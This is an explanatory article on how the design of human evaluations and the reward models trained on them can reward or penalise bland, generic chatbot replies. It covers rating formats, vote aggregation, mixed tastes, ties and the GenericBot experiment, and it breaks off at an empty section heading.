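# How the design of human evaluation rewards or penalises bland chatbot replies

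## Bland replies and the ways people rate chatbots

Human evaluation of a chatbot means asking people to judge what it writes. Researchers use the judgments to decide which of two systems is better. Developers also train chatbots on them, so a quirk of the judging task can affect how the next chatbot writes. One long-standing worry about these tasks concerns bland replies, such as "That's nice", which are hard to fault and could fit almost anywhere.

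Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she got her grandmother's sewing machine running again after ten years in the attic. One reply is "That's great! You must be so happy." Another is "Ten years in an attic usually ruins the drive belt. Is that what you had to replace?"

Researchers can ask people to rate a pair of replies in several ways. On a Likert scale, a short ordered scale that usually runs from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5, a rater reads the user's message and scores one reply; a different rater may well score the other. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees both replies and picks one. Some studies replace the score with two yes-or-no labels, one for whether the reply makes sense in context and one for whether it is specific to that context. In ACUTE-Eval, a protocol from 2019, the rater reads two entire conversations, where a given exchange might be only one of six, and chooses the better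 speaker. In an interactive study, the rater writes the messages herself instead of reading prepared ones.

### What counts as bland

A bland, or generic, reply is one that would fit many different contexts and adds little to the one it appears in. For example, "That's great!" could answer news of a repaired sewing machine, a new job or a good sandwich. In *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) describe such replies as made up mostly of very common words and able to answer a wide range of messages. People also call replies bland for being vague, short, evasive or the same as everyone else's, but these faults coincide with genericness less often than this loose usage suggests.

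*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calls a reply vague if it makes broad statements about many aspects of a question and gives no concrete information on any. Asked about the health benefits of exercise, a vague reply says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. A specific reply says that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague reply is poor, but it isn't generic, because nobody could send it in response to the news about the sewing machine. Bharadwaj and colleagues also treat length as a separate feature, and try to build test pairs that differ in one feature while the others stay roughly constant.

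Shortness is the easiest of these properties to measure and probably the most misleading. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) lists "Peter." among one system's answers to "What is your name?", which is a specific answer in one word. "I don't know what you are talking about" has eight words and fits nearly any message.

An evasive reply withholds an answer that the system could have given. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) connects this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs. If someone asks what colour grass is, "I don't know" breaks the maxim, unless the system has no answer to give. A rater who wants to mark evasion therefore has to guess what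 the system could have produced. Evasive replies can also be specific. For example, "I'd rather not discuss what that sewing machine is worth" dodges a question but fits only one conversation.

Finally, a reply can suit its context and still be much like the replies the system gives everyone else. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured their similarity by converting them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to one request exceeded 0.8, on a scale where random pairs of replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models also resembled one another, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

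Researchers disagree about how much of that is real sameness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those already exceeded the 0.8 threshold. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so this correction doesn't account for all of the similarity. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same requests, so their data can't show whether people would repeat each other less. Some requests do produce clear repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. A rater who sees only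 one of those replies may find it apt, and can't tell that about 600 others make the same comparison.

Studies of "bland" or "generic" chatbots measure different but related faults. Li and colleagues measured sameness by counting the distinct words and word pairs across all of a system's output. Khayrallah and Sedoc tested how strongly a model favoured one stock phrase. The questions researchers ask raters vary just as much. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) reviewed 20 recent papers on open-ended chatbots and found 21 differently worded rating dimensions, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. "Informativeness" meant new information in one paper, and unique words and clauses on several topics in another. "Specificity" meant either fitting the context or being about films, depending on the study. Finch and Choi propose combining these, together with "diversity"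 of wording, into a single dimension of informativeness. That would make papers easier to compare, but it would also merge faults that a chatbot can have separately. For example, a reply can use varied words and still ignore what the user wrote.

### The "I don't know" problem

Raters met the generic reply early because the first neural chatbots produced it in bulk. Those chatbots were sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read a message and generate a reply word by word. Developers trained them on millions of message-reply pairs to give high probability to whatever reply had actually followed. Write S for the message and T for the reply. In use, the system searches for the T with the highest value of

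log p(T | S),

that is, for the single most probable reply.

Choosing the most probable reply can favour bland answers, because the sensible answers split the probability between them. Suppose a hundred people in a training set answer the question "What is your name?". Ninety-seven give their names, all different, and three say "I don't know". Each name then has a probability of about 1%, while "I don't know" has 3% and is the most probable reply.

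Li and colleagues saw this pattern in a model they trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. As replies to "what is your name?", the model gave "I don't know." an average log-likelihood of −0.91 and "My name is Robert." an average of −1.55, where a value closer to zero means more likely. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", but four stock strings, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the standard system's output.

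Wu and colleagues use translation as a comparison to explain why the same kind of network did not fail in this way elsewhere. The sentence "I would add Metropolis to the list" has a couple of valid French translations, which share most of their words. In conversation, the same sentence could prompt praise for the film, a comment on the director or a question about whether the film is based on a book. These replies have mostly frequent words in common, so a network that has to cover all of them at once learns to favour those words.

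The remedy that Li and colleagues tried was to change what the system searches for. One version of their new objective is

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T),

where p(T) is the probability of the reply regardless of the message and λ sets the strength of the penalty. "I don't know" is likely after almost anything, so it has a high p(T) and loses points. "My name is Robert" is likely only after a few questions and loses fewer. Another version rewards replies from which one could guess the original message, and nobody can guess a question back from "I don't know".

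The likelihood objective can't be the only cause of bland replies, though. Khayrallah and Sedoc trained a later type of network on everyday dialogues written for learners of English, and checked how often it scored "I don't know" above the true reply from its own training data. With standard settings this happened 71.5% of the time. After a thorough search over settings such as vocabulary size and regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its data too closely), it happened less than 5% of the time, with the same data and no special penalty on generic replies. So poor tuning caused much of the problem, at least in that set-up.

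Their human ratings changed much less. Crowdworkers scored single replies from 1 to 5, and average interestingness was 2.6 for the standard model, 2.7 for the tuned one and 4.0 for human replies. This is weaker evidence about raters than it may look, because the check on "I don't know" measured the model's internal scores, not how often raters saw the phrase.

### The choices in a rating protocol

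A protocol is the full design of a human evaluation: who the raters are, what they see, what questions they answer, and on what scale. Most protocols can be described by their position on each row of this grid.

| Choice | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the judgment | A score for one reply or one chatbot | A choice between two |
| Unit | A single reply | A whole conversation |
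| Origin of the text | Static: the chatbot adds a reply to a prepared context | Interactive: a person chats with the chatbot |
| Place of the rater | Participant, who did the chatting | Onlooker, who reads what others wrote |
| Question | Broad: overall quality, engagingness | Narrow: sense, specificity, interest |

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, set out much of this grid and ran five of its combinations. Their pairwise per-turn method shows how elaborate a protocol can be. A crowdworker plays a character described in two sentences and opens with "Hi!". Two chatbots each draft a reply. The worker sees both in random order, answers the question "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" and explains the choice in writing. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, which continues until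 each side has had six turns. If a worker keeps picking pleasant, generic replies, the chatbot's side of the conversation therefore consists of them, and the worker judges later replies in that context.

The usual argument for comparisons is that people are better at telling which of two things is greater than at placing one thing on an absolute scale. One rater may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and scores can also shift over time. Smith and colleagues found that their single-chatbot scores depended heavily on the day of collection, so they had to run all four of their chatbots at the same time to make the scores comparable. But comparing every pair takes many evaluations, since ten chatbots make 45 pairs. In *iEval*, Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu (2022) tried a compromise in which each rater chats with four chatbots and then sorts them into Bad, Okay and Good, with ties allowed.

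Static evaluation is cheap and was long the normal practice. Of the 20 papers that Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 used it and 2 used interactive evaluation. In the static designs they describe, researchers take an excerpt from a conversation between two humans and have the system write only the last line. The rater can tell whether "That's great!" is acceptable at that point, but not whether the system would also have written it at several earlier points.

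Raters can judge a live conversation without taking part in it, by reading the log of somebody else's chat. In a variant called self-chat, a chatbot talks to a copy of itself and raters read the result, which Smith and colleagues advise treating with some scepticism. Svikhnushina and colleagues argue that the person who chats should also be the judge, at least where emotions are concerned. They give the example of a guest who complains about a cold hotel room and an observer who likes the cold and so underrates the complaint. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but their own raters were acting out feelings from a script the researchers gave them, which differs from having a real complaint. Paid role-play also differs from settings where people use a chatbot because they want to and researchers can look at how long they stay.

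The wording of the question has the most direct effect on how judges rate bland replies. Li and colleagues tested their penalty on generic replies by showing crowdworkers pairs of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges per pair. The new system beat the ordinary one by a modest, statistically significant margin, but the instructions told judges to prefer the reply that was more specific to the message over the more generic one. The result therefore shows that people can recognise specificity when asked to, but not which replies they would have chosen without that instruction. In a separate task that did not mention specificity, judges rated the new system's replies for overall quality from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.84. Judges did not rate the ordinary system this way, so there is no score to compare.

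### How labels become a reward model

Developers train a reward model on human labels to predict how highly people would rate a reply. The model takes a message and a reply and outputs one number, r. Developers can then score millions of replies without asking people to rate each one.

When the labels are choices between two replies, a collection known as preference data, the standard link between r and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj and colleagues give as the basis for reward models in current practice. For replies A and B to the same message,

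P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A and B have equal values of r, each has an even chance of winning. If r(A) exceeds r(B) by 1, A should win about 73% of the time, and if it exceeds it by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If 70 out of 100 raters pick the reply about the drive belt over "That's great!", that pair, taken alone, fits best when the belt reply's r is higher by the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. Adding ten to every r would change no prediction, because only the differences matter.

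In practice, only one or a few people often judge each pair of replies. The reward model is a neural network that has to score replies no rater saw, and it scores them using whatever features of the text were associated with winning in the training data.

When the labels are ratings, developers fit r to the scores, typically by minimising the squared difference between r and the raters' numbers. The r of a reply then approaches the average score that people would give to replies like it. If "That's great!" and the belt reply both average 4, both get an r of 4, even if most people would pick the belt reply when they saw the two together. Soudani, Petcu and colleagues (2026) describe an example from evaluation, the dialogue scorer USR, in *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation*. USR uses a regression on human judgments to combine five partial scores, including one for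 how interesting the reply is, into a single score for overall quality. Smith and colleagues warn that trained scorers of this general kind can be biased, may work poorly on text unlike their training data, and can be gamed.

To train a chatbot on r, developers have it write replies, score them with the reward model, and use a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more probable. To filter with r, they leave the chatbot unchanged, have it draft several replies to each message, and send the user only the highest-scoring one.

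## Why a rating method can miss or reward blandness in principle

A rating method can favour a bland chatbot even if every rater answers honestly. Sometimes the cause is the arithmetic that combines many judgments into one result, and sometimes it is that each rater sees only a little of the chatbot's output.

### Averages and win rates

Suppose one chatbot answers every message with a bland reply, and raters always score it 3 out of 5. A second chatbot writes specific replies, of which 60% suit the user and score 4, while the other 40% miss the point and score 1. The second chatbot averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, which is lower than the bland one's 3. But if raters compare the two side by side and pick the reply they would have scored higher, the specific chatbot wins 60% of the time.

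The result reverses if the specific replies score 5 with probability 0.45 and 2 otherwise. They then average 3.35, which is higher than the bland chatbot's average, but lose 55% of the comparisons. So neither format inherently penalises blandness. Comparisons count narrow and huge wins equally, which favours a chatbot that is usually a little better, while averaging favours one that is occasionally much better.

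*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a general rule for which system each method favours, based on the difference between two systems' scores on each test message. Comparing average scores favours the system that is ahead on the average difference, while the Bradley–Terry model favours the one that is ahead on the median difference. The two can favour different systems, as in the first example, where the differences are +1 (60% of the time) and −2 (40%), so the median is +1 but the average is −0.2. When Peyrard and colleagues re-analysed 296 sets of scores from automatic metrics, the choice between such methods changed which system came out best in about 30% of them.

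They recommend Bradley–Terry because a few extreme scores can drag an average but not a median. They find it very odd to suppose that the better system does worse on most test items, and say that anyone who believes this should fix the test instead. This argument is convincing when the extreme scores are measurement errors, but with bland replies those scores may be the whole reason for choosing one chatbot over the other. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) points out that people may like a system less even though it wins most of its comparisons, if it sometimes fails catastrophically. An example could be a chatbot that usually asks good questions but occasionally congratulates someone on a bereavement. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) recommends reporting both kinds of ranking, after finding that they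 often disagreed in a machine-translation task. That seems sensible here too, because a disagreement between the rankings is a sign that one chatbot is steady and the other is erratic.

Averaging Likert scores also assumes that the steps between scores are equal, but the step from 3 to 4 may mean more to a rater than the step from 2 to 3. If it means twice as much, a 4 should count as a 5, which raises the specific chatbot's average in the first example from 2.8 to 3.4. It now beats the bland chatbot on average, although no rater has changed her mind about any reply. Its win rate stays at 60%.

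Even with equal steps, rounding can reverse a preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky model a rater who values each reply at an exact number between 0 and 5 and rounds it up to a whole number. Suppose she values every bland reply at 2.1, which rounds up to 3. She values half of the specific replies at 1.9, which rounds up to 2, and the other half at 2.9, which rounds up to 3. The specific replies are worth more to her on average (2.4 against 2.1) but score lower (2.5 against 3), because rounding adds 0.9 to each bland reply and only 0.1 to each specific one.

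Rounding never adds more than a point, so it can only change the order of systems of similar quality. It can also hurt the bland chatbot, whose replies would gain only 0.1 if they were worth 2.9 each. But rounding can distort a chatbot's score more when its replies are all worth about the same, because a varied chatbot's rounding errors partly average out. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, which removes the problem.

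System-level probabilistic assessment, a method proposed for open-ended tasks, does away with scores for single outputs. Instead, each rater reads several outputs from both systems and estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one system is the better writer. Each rater can then decide how much an occasional very bad output matters. In a test, 90 crowdworkers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Their estimates matched all five of the results that the researchers expected, such as a preference for each model over the next smaller one. Averages of 1-to-5 ratings matched two.

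This is weaker evidence against Likert scores than it sounds. The averages put the four models in the expected order, though two of the three gaps were not statistically significant. The one surprising result was that human stories averaged lower than the largest model's, but that difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. So the ratings in this test seem to have missed differences between systems more than they reversed them. The new question also has a limitation, since it measures how likely people are to prefer a system but not how strongly.

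### Mixed tastes

All of this can happen with a single rater. When raters have different tastes, a bland reply can also win by being everyone's second choice.

Suppose that users like the one who repaired her grandmother's sewing machine fall into three equal groups. One group most likes a question about the drive belt, another a question about the grandmother, and the third a question about what the user will sew first. Every group ranks "That's great!" second and has no interest in the other two replies. When they choose between "That's great!" and the question about the belt, only the first group picks the question, so the bland reply wins two to one. It beats each of the other questions by the same margin. Any two of the questions tie when compared with each other, if people with no interest in either choose at random.

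A Bradley–Terry reward model fits these votes exactly by scoring "That's great!" ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than each specific reply. A chatbot that always sends the highest-scoring reply will then send "That's great!" to everyone, even though it is nobody's favourite.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but does not reach the reward model, such as the missing information about the groups here. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons with hidden context ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the alternatives. In this example, "That's great!" scores 2/3 because it has a two-thirds chance against each rival. Each specific reply scores 4/9, the average of a one-third chance against the bland reply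 and an even chance against each of the other two.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any value. Real reward models score replies from their features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that a reward that is a linear function of those features behaves differently, and can even violate a unanimous preference.

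Whether it is a mistake to send everyone "That's great!" depends on how much people like this second choice. If each person values her favourite reply at 1 and the two that don't interest her at 0, each specific reply is worth 1/3 on average. If the bland reply is worth 0.6 to everyone, it is the best single reply to send, and the reward model has found a reasonable compromise. If it is worth only 0.2, any of the specific replies would be better on average. But people would vote the same way in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover average values from comparisons alone. Fitting a model to ratings by least squares does recover them if people report their values accurately, but the difficulties with Likert scales then apply again.

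The example also assumes that people always pick the reply they value more, however small the difference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead assumes that people choose with some randomness and are more consistent when the difference is large. In its model, each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value to that person multiplied by β, a number that sets how closely choices follow values. With β = 5, someone picks a reply worth 1 over a worthless one 99% of the time, but picks one worth 0.2 over a worthless one only 73% of the time. If the bland reply is worth 0.2, it now wins just 49% of its comparisons with each specific reply. The randomness makes the results partly reflect how strongly people prefer a reply, but the bland reply can still win when it is worth less on average. If it is worth 0.3, it wins about 55% of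 the time, although each specific reply has an average value of 1/3.

Gölz and colleagues work out how bad the worst case can be. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee that the best achievable average value is less than

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

times the average value it delivers. For β = 5 this factor is about 2.5. The guarantee they prove for Borda count is the square of that, or about 6.4. These are limits for the most awkward populations imaginable, and they don't estimate how much real chatbots lose.

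One response to the Borda result is to use a voting rule that respects majorities, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes. In its example, two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the majority's first choice and wins both head-to-head contests, but red has the higher Borda count because the majority rank it second. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that ordinary reward learning also respects majorities when a single person judges each comparison.

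None of this would help the user with the sewing machine, because "That's great!" wins every head-to-head contest, so any rule that follows majorities picks it too. A better remedy would be to give the reward model the user's group, so that each group could get its favourite reply. The chatbot could also write a new reply, such as one that asks about both the belt and the grandmother. Elections, by contrast, have a fixed list of candidates, a difference that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives as one reason for caution about the comparison with voting.

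Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of values for each reply, so that developers can see where people disagree. Developers can then avoid risk by choosing the reply with the best low-end estimate. In a test on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best risk-averse version. The same caution would probably favour bland replies. Everybody finds "That's great!" tolerable, while any given specific reply interests only one group in three, so the bland reply has the best low-end estimate.

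### Forced choices between acceptable replies

Comparisons also hide when raters have no preference. If both replies are acceptable and a rater has to pick one, she may choose based on something minor, such as length or a friendly tone.

Suppose 100 raters choose between "That's great!" and the question about the drive belt. Forty have a preference, 22 for the belt question and 18 for the bland reply. The other 60 think either would do, so the result depends on how they respond.

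| The 60 undecided raters | Votes, bland to specific | Reply with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds pick the shorter reply | 58 to 42 | Bland, by 0.32 |
| Two-thirds pick the longer reply | 38 to 62 | Specific, by 0.49 |
| Each tosses a coin | 48 to 52 | Specific, by 0.08 |
| All mark a tie, and the developer discards ties | 18 to 22 | Specific, by 0.20 |

When raters have no preference but must pick a reply, a habit unrelated to blandness can decide their choice, and so reward or penalise bland replies. Even if these raters choose at random, their votes dilute the preferences of the others. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) makes this argument formally: if people are sometimes indifferent but cannot say so, the learned reward does not accurately reflect how strong their preferences are.

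Ties on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots, give some evidence of how often raters are undecided. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties there are concentrated among closely matched chatbots, with a median tie rate of 21% for such pairs. A tie-breaking habit could also most easily change the winner in these pairs. Whether the paper discarded ties, split them as half-votes or counted them against one side, the margins between closely matched chatbots stayed small, and separating them would take thousands of judgments.

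Letting raters mark ties and training on them can make a reward model rely less on irrelevant features such as length, but it does not penalise blandness. If one of two tied replies is much longer, a model that learns to score them equally also learns that length alone should not raise the score. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on this idea by choosing the ties that should do most to reduce the model's reliance on such features. If the developer counts each tie in the example as half a vote for each side, however, the result is 48 to 52, the same as with the coin tosses. The reward model then learns that "That's great!" is nearly as good as the belt question, which may well be what these raters think.

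Indifference and disagreement also look alike in pooled votes, since both produce an even split. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) separates them by comparing prompts that have several correct answers with pairs of replies that people can hardly tell apart. Its reward model matched people's preferences significantly worse when several answers were correct, but did about as well on indistinguishable pairs as on distinguishable ones. This result comes from one model, but it suggests that mixed tastes may cause more trouble than ties. A trained reward model's scores may also not reflect a split. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models predicted gaps about as wide for pairs that divided the annotators as for pairs on which they agreed.

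### Repetition within a conversation

Better vote-counting can't recover information that raters never saw. A chatbot with only three stock replies has to repeat itself by its fourth turn. If it picks among them at random, it repeats itself by its second turn in a third of conversations and by its third turn in 78%. A rater who judges only one reply can't detect this repetition. She may fairly give "That's great!" a 3, and the chatbot with three stock replies then gets the same score as one that could have written a thousand other replies of equal quality.

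A rater who sees only one reply from each chatbot may be surer of her verdict than she should be. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked people to compare two image generators, one of which scrambled the words of each request before drawing. People generally grew more certain as they saw more pictures, but those who saw only one from each generator were also surprisingly certain. The researchers think this is because people who see one picture don't imagine how much a system's output can vary, and they advise showing at least four. The test used pictures, so it supports the point about chatbots only by analogy.

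Multi-turn evaluation lets raters notice repetition, but a chatbot can avoid repeating itself with a slightly larger stock of phrases. If it picks at random from 30 stock replies, it gets through six turns without a repeat in 59% of conversations. If it also avoids replies it has already used, it can go 30 turns without a repeat. So a chatbot with enough phrases for the length of the conversation can avoid repetition even if none of them is specific to what the user wrote.

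A single-turn study can also reveal repetition by accident, if one rater scores many replies from the same chatbot and sees "That's great!" for the third time. Her scores may then fall, unless she judges each reply on its own, as raters are usually told to do. Repetition is also not always a fault. People say "that's nice" more than once in an ordinary chat, so a rater who notices a chatbot doing the same may not mind.

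### Sameness across users

Longer conversations don't help raters notice that a chatbot gives different people the same reply, such as comparing time to a river, because each person may see it only once.

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) describes this in terms of a judge who guesses whether a person or a model wrote a sentence. Suppose people answer a certain message with any of 100 good replies, all equally often. One model does the same, and another always sends the same one of the hundred. A judge who reads one reply at a time and doesn't know how often each model sends each reply can do no better than chance against either. A judge who knew that the second model always sends the same reply could say "model" whenever it appeared. If half of the replies came from people, she would be wrong only 0.5% of the time,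 when a person happened to write that reply.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the best possible judge of whether a reply came from a person or the model needs only the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the model would. They computed the second from the model. To estimate the first, they asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how "typical" each sentence was, from 1 to 5. For sentences from Reddit, a discussion website, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred. Their measure, HUSE, is twice the error rate of a classifier that uses both numbers. It is 0 if the classifier can always tell the model from people and 1 if it can do no better than chance.

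The next test of HUSE used a chit-chat model at two temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly a model sticks to its most probable words. When it was lowered from 1.0 to 0.7, the score based on ratings alone rose from 0.56 to 0.92, but the diversity part of HUSE fell from 1.00 to 0.57, and the overall score fell from 0.56 to 0.49. The model had become easier to tell from people, but a researcher looking only at the ratings would have concluded that it had greatly improved.

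Part of that contrast may come from the question raters were asked. Replies that fit many contexts tend to be common, so raters who judge how typical a sentence is should give bland replies high scores almost by definition. Asking how interesting the reply is might have produced a smaller rise. HUSE also requires the model's probabilities, so outsiders can't compute it for a chatbot whose developer keeps them private.

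Li and colleagues counted distinct words across all of a chatbot's output, which also misses this kind of sameness. Hashimoto and colleagues note that a model can memorise one line for each message and still score well if the lines differ between messages.

A simpler solution is to show raters several replies to the same message. Hashimoto and colleagues rejected this as expensive, but Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found that it works fairly well. They had crowdworkers write sets of replies that varied either in content or only in wording. One prompt was "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?". A set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while the replies in the other set were all rewordings of "not much". Other workers then rated how diverse each set was, and their ratings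 separated the two kinds much better than any automatic measure did.

In pilot tests, people gave varied sets of replies lower diversity scores if the replies were poor, so Tevet and Berant had workers rate quality first and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. Workers also struggled with sets of more than ten replies. Later studies mostly use language models to rate diversity and check the ratings against human judgements. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), people's choice of the more diverse of two sets matched a language model's ratings 80.6% of the time. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people compared a model trained for variety with an ordinary one on 18 prompts. They judged the first more diverse on 17 prompts and called the other a tie.

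Sameness across users may not always deserve a penalty from raters. Hashimoto and colleagues want a model to produce every good reply that people would, but they accept that for some tasks one good reply is enough. Someone who asks for a single metaphor about time may be happy with "time is a river". A teacher who reads that metaphor in thirty essays has more reason to complain, as does a user who keeps coming back for new ideas.

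A high diversity rating doesn't rule out blandness. "That's great!", "Are you serious?" and "Who cares?" differ a lot in content, but each of them could answer almost any piece of news.

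## Experiments with deliberately generic or more specific chatbots

Arithmetic can show only that a rating method might favour bland replies. To test whether real raters give such replies good scores, researchers can build a deliberately bland chatbot and ask people to judge it. Two experiments, published in 2019 and 2020, did roughly this. Their chatbots are long out of date, but the results are still useful evidence about raters because the researchers knew how generic each chatbot was.

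### GenericBot

In 2020 Google announced a chatbot called Meena and a new way to score it, described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). Crowdworkers label each reply separately, first deciding whether it makes sense in context. They should say that it doesn't if anything about it seems confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply does make sense, they also decide whether it is specific to the context. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis" but not a specific one, while a reply that mentions Roger Federer is both.

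A chatbot's sensibleness is the percentage of its replies that make sense, and its specificity is the percentage that are also specific. Its overall score, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), is the average of these two percentages.

GenericBot was built to show why the specificity label was needed. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". It was compared with DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft.

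| Chatbot | Sensibleness | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

Judged only on whether its replies made sense, a program with two stock answers would have ranked above a neural network. The raters' instructions largely explain this, because every fault they list is one a reply can commit by saying too much, and they don't include saying too little as a fault.

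Raters still rejected some of GenericBot's replies. Of the nine that the paper prints with their labels, five failed. In one conversation, the chatbot's side had named Fiji as its favourite island, and the other speaker asked what was nice about it. Raters did not consider "I don't know" a sensible reply. This contradicts Google's own announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), which calls "I don't know" a sensible response to any question. Nine replies are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that GenericBot's 70% depended heavily on which contexts the researchers chose.

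The choice to weight the two labels equally matters less than it may seem. If sensibleness has weight w and specificity has weight 1 − w, GenericBot scores 70w and DialoGPT scores 62w + 39(1 − w). GenericBot wins only if

8w > 39(1 − w),

which means that w must be more than 39/47, or about 83%. Because only sensible replies can count as specific, w is also the value of a sensible generic reply when a specific one is worth 1. So GenericBot would win only if a bland reply were worth more than 83% of a specific one.

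The weights matter more when chatbots are closely matched. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, tied at 56% overall when people chatted with them. Mitsuku made sense more often (72% against 68%) but was specific less often (40% against 45%), so any extra weight on sense would have put Mitsuku ahead, and any on specificity would have favoured Cleverbot.

Raters also agreed less about specificity than about sensibleness. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. This is a drawback because specificity is the label that penalises bland replies. But random disagreement mostly averages out over a large test. When the researchers evaluated one version of Meena seven times, its score had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with a 16-point gap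 between GenericBot and DialoGPT.

To check SSA, the researchers asked other crowdworkers whether each reply looked like one a person might give. Across chatbots, these judgments tracked SSA closely (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). They tracked sensibleness alone even more closely (0.99), and specificity less closely (0.89). The researchers see this as support for SSA, but the results give little support for its specificity half. If anything, they suggest that asking whether a reply seems human is much like asking whether it makes sense, and so might not penalise bland replies. The evidence for that is also weak, because chatbots that scored higher on one label tended to score higher on the other, which makes the effects hard to separate.

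### When a generic reply is the right one

People don't score 100% for specificity either. When crowdworkers wrote replies to the same test contexts, 94% of their replies made sense and 69% were specific. In live chats between two people, the figures were 97% and 75%. So between a fifth and a quarter of human replies were sensible but generic. Adiwardana and colleagues attribute this to a momentary lack of ideas, interest or knowledge. That must be true of some of these replies, but others were probably appropriate, as "Bye!" is in answer to "See you tomorrow!"

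*More than Chit-Chat* (2024), a study of small talk for robots, found a much larger gap. On a scale where higher means more specific, human replies averaged 1.66 and replies from language models averaged 4.54. The models' replies were also much longer and kept to the theme less well. In small talk, at least, these models were too specific, which is the opposite of GenericBot's fault. SSA would not detect this, because it gives a generic reply half the credit of a specific one even where the generic reply is better.

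### Single replies and live chats

GenericBot's scores come from a static evaluation. The researchers collected 1,477 contexts of one to three turns, had each chatbot reply once to each context, and showed every reply to five crowdworkers. They did not include GenericBot in their interactive evaluation, in which a worker chatted with a chatbot about anything for 14 to 28 turns and labelled its replies.

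GenericBot would probably have done worse in live conversations, because it has only two replies and a worker who has read "I don't know" several times may well stop rating it as sensible. About a third of live conversations with an early version of Meena contained repetition towards the end. When the researchers added a rule to remove repeated replies, Meena's interactive score rose from 74% to 79%.

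Specificity scores can also rise in live chat. Cleverbot's rose from 28% in the static test to 45% in conversation. The researchers suggest that Cleverbot could steer live chats towards topics it handled well. The static test's fixed contexts prevent this.

Other researchers have since reused both labels, and Google later trained its chatbot LaMDA on labels of this kind. In *Socio-Emotional Response Generation* (Vanel, Ramos Vela and colleagues, 2024), trained annotators used consistency and specificity to filter out poor replies before rating the rest in detail. Their agreement on which replies to keep (alpha = 0.51) was higher than that of Google's crowdworkers, though the task was different.

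*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) reverses the questions and asks raters to mark replies that did not make sense or were not specific. As a result, if a careless rater marks nothing, every reply counts as specific, including "That's great!".

### Word rarity as a measure of specificity

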